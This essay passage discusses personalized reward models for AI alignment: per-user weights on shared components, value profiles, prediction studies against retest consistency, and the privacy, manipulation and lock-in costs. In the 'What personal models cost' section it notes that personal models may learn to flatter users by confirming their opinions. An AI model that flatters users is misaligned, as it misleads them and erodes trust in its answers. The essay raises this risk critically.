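Group labels predict answers better when the question is closely related to what defines the group, as when party affiliation predicts a political opinion. They are also useful for checking whether a model works worse for some groups than for others.

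### A few weights per person

A more promising approach assumes that people judge answers by the same considerations but give them different importance. If f₁ to f_K are reward functions that everyone shares, and w₁ to w_K are one person's weights, that person's reward for an answer is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

Once a system has learned the shared functions, it needs only K numbers for each new user. Barreto and colleagues use this design, as does *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

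Suppose there are three components: detail, warmth and caution. Nadia and Tom, who disagreed about the curfew, each ask a chatbot whether to quit their job and open a bakery. Answer A is a long list of risks, and answer B is short and encouraging.

| Component | Answer A | Answer B | Nadia's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Warmth | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
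| Caution | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

For Nadia, A scores 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, and B scores 1.3. For Tom, A scores 1.7 and B scores 3.1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives an 89 percent chance that Nadia picks A and a 20 percent chance that Tom does. If half the annotators were like Nadia and half like Tom, a pooled model would predict about a 54 percent chance of picking A for everybody, which is badly wrong for both of them.

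The system estimates a new user's weights from their choices, leaving the components fixed. If Priya picks B, three times her weight on warmth probably exceeds twice her weight on detail plus three times her weight on caution. Each further choice narrows the possibilities, and the system selects the weights that make all her choices most probable. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough to estimate someone's weights. The estimate must be rough, because ten choices between two answers can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of person.

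Training finds the components and the annotators' weights together, by searching for the combination that best explains everyone's choices, so nobody has to name the components in advance. The data must show which choices came from the same person, but an anonymous ID is enough. A table of 1,000 people's scores for 10,000 answers has ten million entries, but with three components, 33,000 numbers can generate all of them. However, the components a computer finds may not correspond to anything as clear as warmth.

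It also matters how many people supply the choices. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's average error on its annotators can be from its average error on the whole population. If m people make n comparisons each, the main part of this limit is proportional to

√((variance within people / n + variance between people) / m)

where the variances describe how much the model's errors vary. Suppose they are 0.20 within people and 0.05 between people. With 10,000 comparisons from 100 people, the formula gives 0.023. With 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 people, it gives 0.008. More comparisons from the same 100 people would barely help, because they would still be the same 100 people. By this formula, a developer should collect one comparison each from as many people as possible, but someone who makes a single choice reveals almost nothing about their own weights, so in practice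 each person has to make several.

This design expresses the distinction between shared structure and individual weights as a formula. It also shows how a universal structure can reduce what must be learned about each person. If everyone fit Schwartz's circle of values perfectly, two numbers per person would be enough to give the relative importance of all ten values: where the person's top value lies on the circle and how much it stands out. Real people fit the circle only roughly, so describing them takes more numbers. If everyone had the same weights, a single reward model would be better because it needs less data.

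The design can handle someone who lacks a component, as long as that component covers only one preference. BW, the man who doesn't enjoy music, would get a weight of zero on a music component. But with only a few components, training tends to merge concerns that usually occur together. If nearly all annotators who object to swearing also object to sexual jokes, both may end up in one component. A person who minds only the swearing then gets a compromise weight that is too low for swearing and too high for sexual jokes.

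Restrictions on the weights can also exclude some people. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so their model can't represent someone who dislikes what other people like. Freedman allows negative weights, which a model would need to represent the participants in Bruhin and colleagues' experiments who would pay to reduce a luckier player's earnings.

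Rare concerns are the biggest gap. Many Jains don't eat onions or potatoes. If three of 1,000 annotators are Jains, a component for root vegetables would improve the predictions for three people, while one for humor might improve them for hundreds, so the trained model will have a component for humor instead. A new Jain user could then reject a hundred onion recipes without the system ever learning why, because none of her K weights relates to onions. Barreto and colleagues say their model can adapt to people whose preferences the training data don't reflect, but it can do so only when those preferences are a new mixture of familiar concerns. More components would cover more of the rare concerns, but every new user would have to answer more questions.

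### A model for each person

A separate reward model for Tom would avoid these limits, but it would learn nothing about him from other people's comparisons, so he would probably have to make thousands of his own. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) describes a compromise in which each person gets their own internal adjustments to a common reward model, but everyone's adjustments combine the same limited set of patterns.

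A developer can also give a language model a record of what a person has said or chosen, and have it predict the person's next answer. The model has already learned a lot about people from text, so it can use a single remark, such as the Jain user saying that she doesn't eat onions.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares how well different kinds of information about people predict their ratings. A model was trained on half the raters in each data set and tested on the other half. A sample of a person's past ratings improved the predictions most. A value profile, a short description of the person's values that a language model wrote from those ratings, came second and kept more than 70 percent of their useful information. Demographic facts usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where they were more useful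 than the profiles because they included party affiliation.

A profile shared by a group of people sometimes works nearly as well as individual profiles. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight clusters, each with one shared profile. Predictions for political opinions and for the safety of chatbot conversations were about as good as with individual profiles, but predictions for hate speech worsened much more. People's disagreements may be simpler on some subjects, or the method may have failed to find the right clusters on others.

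### Comparing predictions with people's own consistency

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) turned the answers of 93,279 World Values Survey respondents into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For 800 of these people, it tested how well a model given up to 200 of their statements could predict their answers to other questions. In the simpler version of the test, which grouped similar answers together, GPT-4o was right 55 percent of the time with no information about the person, 60 percent with demographic facts alone, 61 percent with 50 statements and 63 percent with 200.

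Even with 200 statements, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did worse than someone who always guessed the most common answer in the world, who would have been right 65 percent of the time. It did worse because its estimates of what people in general believe were poor. A much smaller model that Jiang and colleagues trained on other respondents' answers reached 75 percent. So the statements did contain information about individuals, but GPT-4o couldn't use it well without training.

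*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison with people's own consistency. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questionnaires and played economic games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read different parts of this material and predicted answers to General Social Survey questions it had not seen. The table shows these results beside Jiang and colleagues' results for trained models.

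| What the prediction used | World Values Survey | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 65% | 59% |
| Demographic facts | 67% | 60% |
| The person's other answers | 73–75% | 69% |
| The interview | – | 69% |
| Interview and other answers | – | 73% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants | – | 75% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

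I find it more informative to measure how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the retest figure each method covers than to divide each accuracy by the retest figure. Demographic facts cover about 5 percent of that gap, the interview and other answers together about 67 percent, and the trained model about 79 percent. With division, guessing the most common answer scores 75 percent without any knowledge of the person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85 percent accuracy reported in an earlier version of this study was such a ratio, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

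Retest consistency is a good benchmark, but a very good model could predict people better than their own earlier answers do. Suppose someone says yes to a question nine times out of ten. Two of their answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90 percent of the time. None of these models has exceeded retest consistency, so they are probably further from the true limit than the table suggests.

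Predictions of Big Five scores from demographic facts were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no better than guessing the average for everyone. With the interview and questionnaires, the error fell to 0.47, compared with a difference of 0.30 when people retook the test.

The most interesting failure was in the economic games, where guessing the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations scored 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and questionnaires, while people's own retest error was 0.21. So people's choices were fairly consistent, but the two-hour interview did not help the model predict them. This fits the earlier evidence that what people say about fairness poorly predicts what they will give up for it. A system that learns someone's values from conversation may therefore predict their opinions correctly but misjudge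 how generous they are.

Much less than two hours of interviewing may be enough to predict a person's opinions. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The first few facts learned about a person seem to improve predictions far more than later ones do.

### Whether the disagreement lasts

These studies depend on data sets that link many judgments to the same person, and there are few large ones.

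| Data set | People | Judgments per person | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 93,279 | 242 | Their own values |
| OpinionQA | about 10,000 | about 73 | American political and social questions |
| Toxic comments (2023 sample) | 5,002 | 22 | Online comments |
| DICES | 160 | about 400 | The safety of chatbot conversations |
| PRISM (as Sorensen and colleagues used it) | about 1,400 | about 6 | Which chatbot answer was better |

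PRISM comes closest to measuring what a chatbot company wants to know, because its annotators chose between answers in their own conversations, including ones about values and controversial subjects. But it has by far the fewest judgments per person, and Sorensen and colleagues found its results noisy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Respondents varied widely in the values they wanted chatbot answers to express, even within the United States, while all 21 language models in the study leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

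A split vote can come from guesswork as well as from lasting disagreement. In one of the data sets that Halpern and colleagues used, about four annotators judged each pair of answers, and on average 63 percent of them agreed with the majority. If four people chose at random, the majority would average about 69 percent, so a figure like this can't show whether annotators differed in taste or were guessing.

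Someone's past judgments help predict their new ones, which is better evidence because it wouldn't happen if disagreement were only noise. But this might partly reflect rating habits. An annotator who calls nearly everything toxic is easy to predict, and an ID number would capture that habit even if it had nothing to do with the annotator's values. In Park and colleagues' retest, people gave the same answer about four times in five after two weeks, which rules out pure chance more directly. None of this shows how much of the disagreement would remain after ten years.

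### What personal models cost

The most obvious drawback of learning about each person is the loss of privacy. A system that learns someone has lost their faith, or thinks their marriage was a mistake, holds information that could hurt them if it leaked. Jiang and colleagues add that people may confide even more in a machine that seems to share their values. Storing a few weights instead of an interview helps somewhat, but a high weight on a religious component still reveals a person's religion. Removing names doesn't solve the problem either, since the model recognized annotators from four demographic facts. Clusters reveal less about each person than individual profiles do, and pairwise calibration needs no personal records.

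Another drawback is flattery. People tend to reward agreement more than correction, so a system that learns what Tom likes may learn that he likes being told he is right. Pooled reward models already have this problem, because most annotators like agreement too. Personal models could make it worse by fitting to the particular opinions Tom most enjoys having confirmed. A developer could refuse to give anyone a positive weight on agreement, but only if agreement showed up as a separate component and someone recognized it. Value profiles have the advantage that Tom could read and correct his own.

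Jiang and colleagues also worry about manipulation, because a system that can predict someone's values can predict which arguments will persuade them. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward models to full personalization, partly because they fear echo chambers. The usual reply is that a single model also pushes people, all in the same direction. I think that is a fair reply to the worry about echo chambers, but it doesn't address manipulation, a risk that grows as the predictions improve.

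Personal models could also hold people to preferences they would have outgrown. A student who wants blunt answers at 19 may not want them at 40, and if the system keeps giving her what she used to like, she has fewer chances to discover that her preferences have changed. Freedman describes the same danger for whole societies. If researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and aligned it with the values of the time, its continued use would have held back later moral change.

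Freedman's remedy is to keep the shared components and regularly fit new weights, which takes few resources. The new weights belong to a "jury" of personal reward models, which rank the possible answers and choose one by a voting rule. The jury also makes it possible to use personal models where everyone must get the same answer, and unlike in pooled training, the designers choose the voting rule deliberately. So far Freedman has tried the method only on simulated people from different centuries. Like any method with fixed components, it also can't give weight to a concern that nobody had when the system learned those components.

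### A floor under personal preferences

Even knowing exactly what someone wants doesn't settle whether an AI should provide it. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) urge developers to align AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", and argue for a minimum standard that no preference may override. They think the AI should try to solve the user's actual problem competently, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and decline if no answer meets all three.

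The AI could still adapt its language and its assumptions about diet or local custom to the user, along with its advice on questions where people reasonably disagree, such as how much to rely on family in old age. But it would not help with a bribe, even where bribery is normal. Kazeev and Phan think such cases are too common to treat as exceptions. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable, and an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

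Critics say that this floor is itself a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be tested independently of anyone's preferences, by checking claims against the facts and advice against its results. A critic can answer that ranking these tests above, say, loyalty or piety is still a value judgment. Kazeev and Phan more or less concede this when they call the commitment to external tests "tradition-bound".

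Others object that a floor needs democratic consent. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators a company could afford. They want developers to publish the floor and let the people it affects challenge it. They reject letting all the affected groups negotiate the standards, because groups that favor corruption or discrimination could write it into the result. But people have less power when they can only challenge a rule than when they help make it, and someone still has to decide which groups are fit to negotiate.

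Supporters of pluralism mostly accept some limits too, so the dispute is largely about where the limits come from. A developer could exclude opinions that are far from everyone else's. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing the reward models that disagree most with the population can still leave a set that matches the split of opinion fairly well. But this is a poor substitute for a floor, because it could exclude the many unusual views that are harmless, such as a Jain's objection to eating onions, while keeping some common views that are harmful, such as parents' belief in hitting their children.

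The floor Kazeev and Phan propose has the opposite weakness of not covering some of their own examples. An AI held to accuracy couldn't say that children need physical punishment to grow up well, if the evidence shows otherwise. But a father who thinks a disobedient child deserves to be hit makes no factual error, and hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Someone who wants help keeping a daughter from marrying outside her caste may also be honest, well informed and within the law. To refuse these requests, an AI would need a rule about harm to other people. Such a rule seems right to me, but it would be a moral judgment without the kind of external test Kazeev and Phan rely on, so its supporters would have to defend it to people who disagree.
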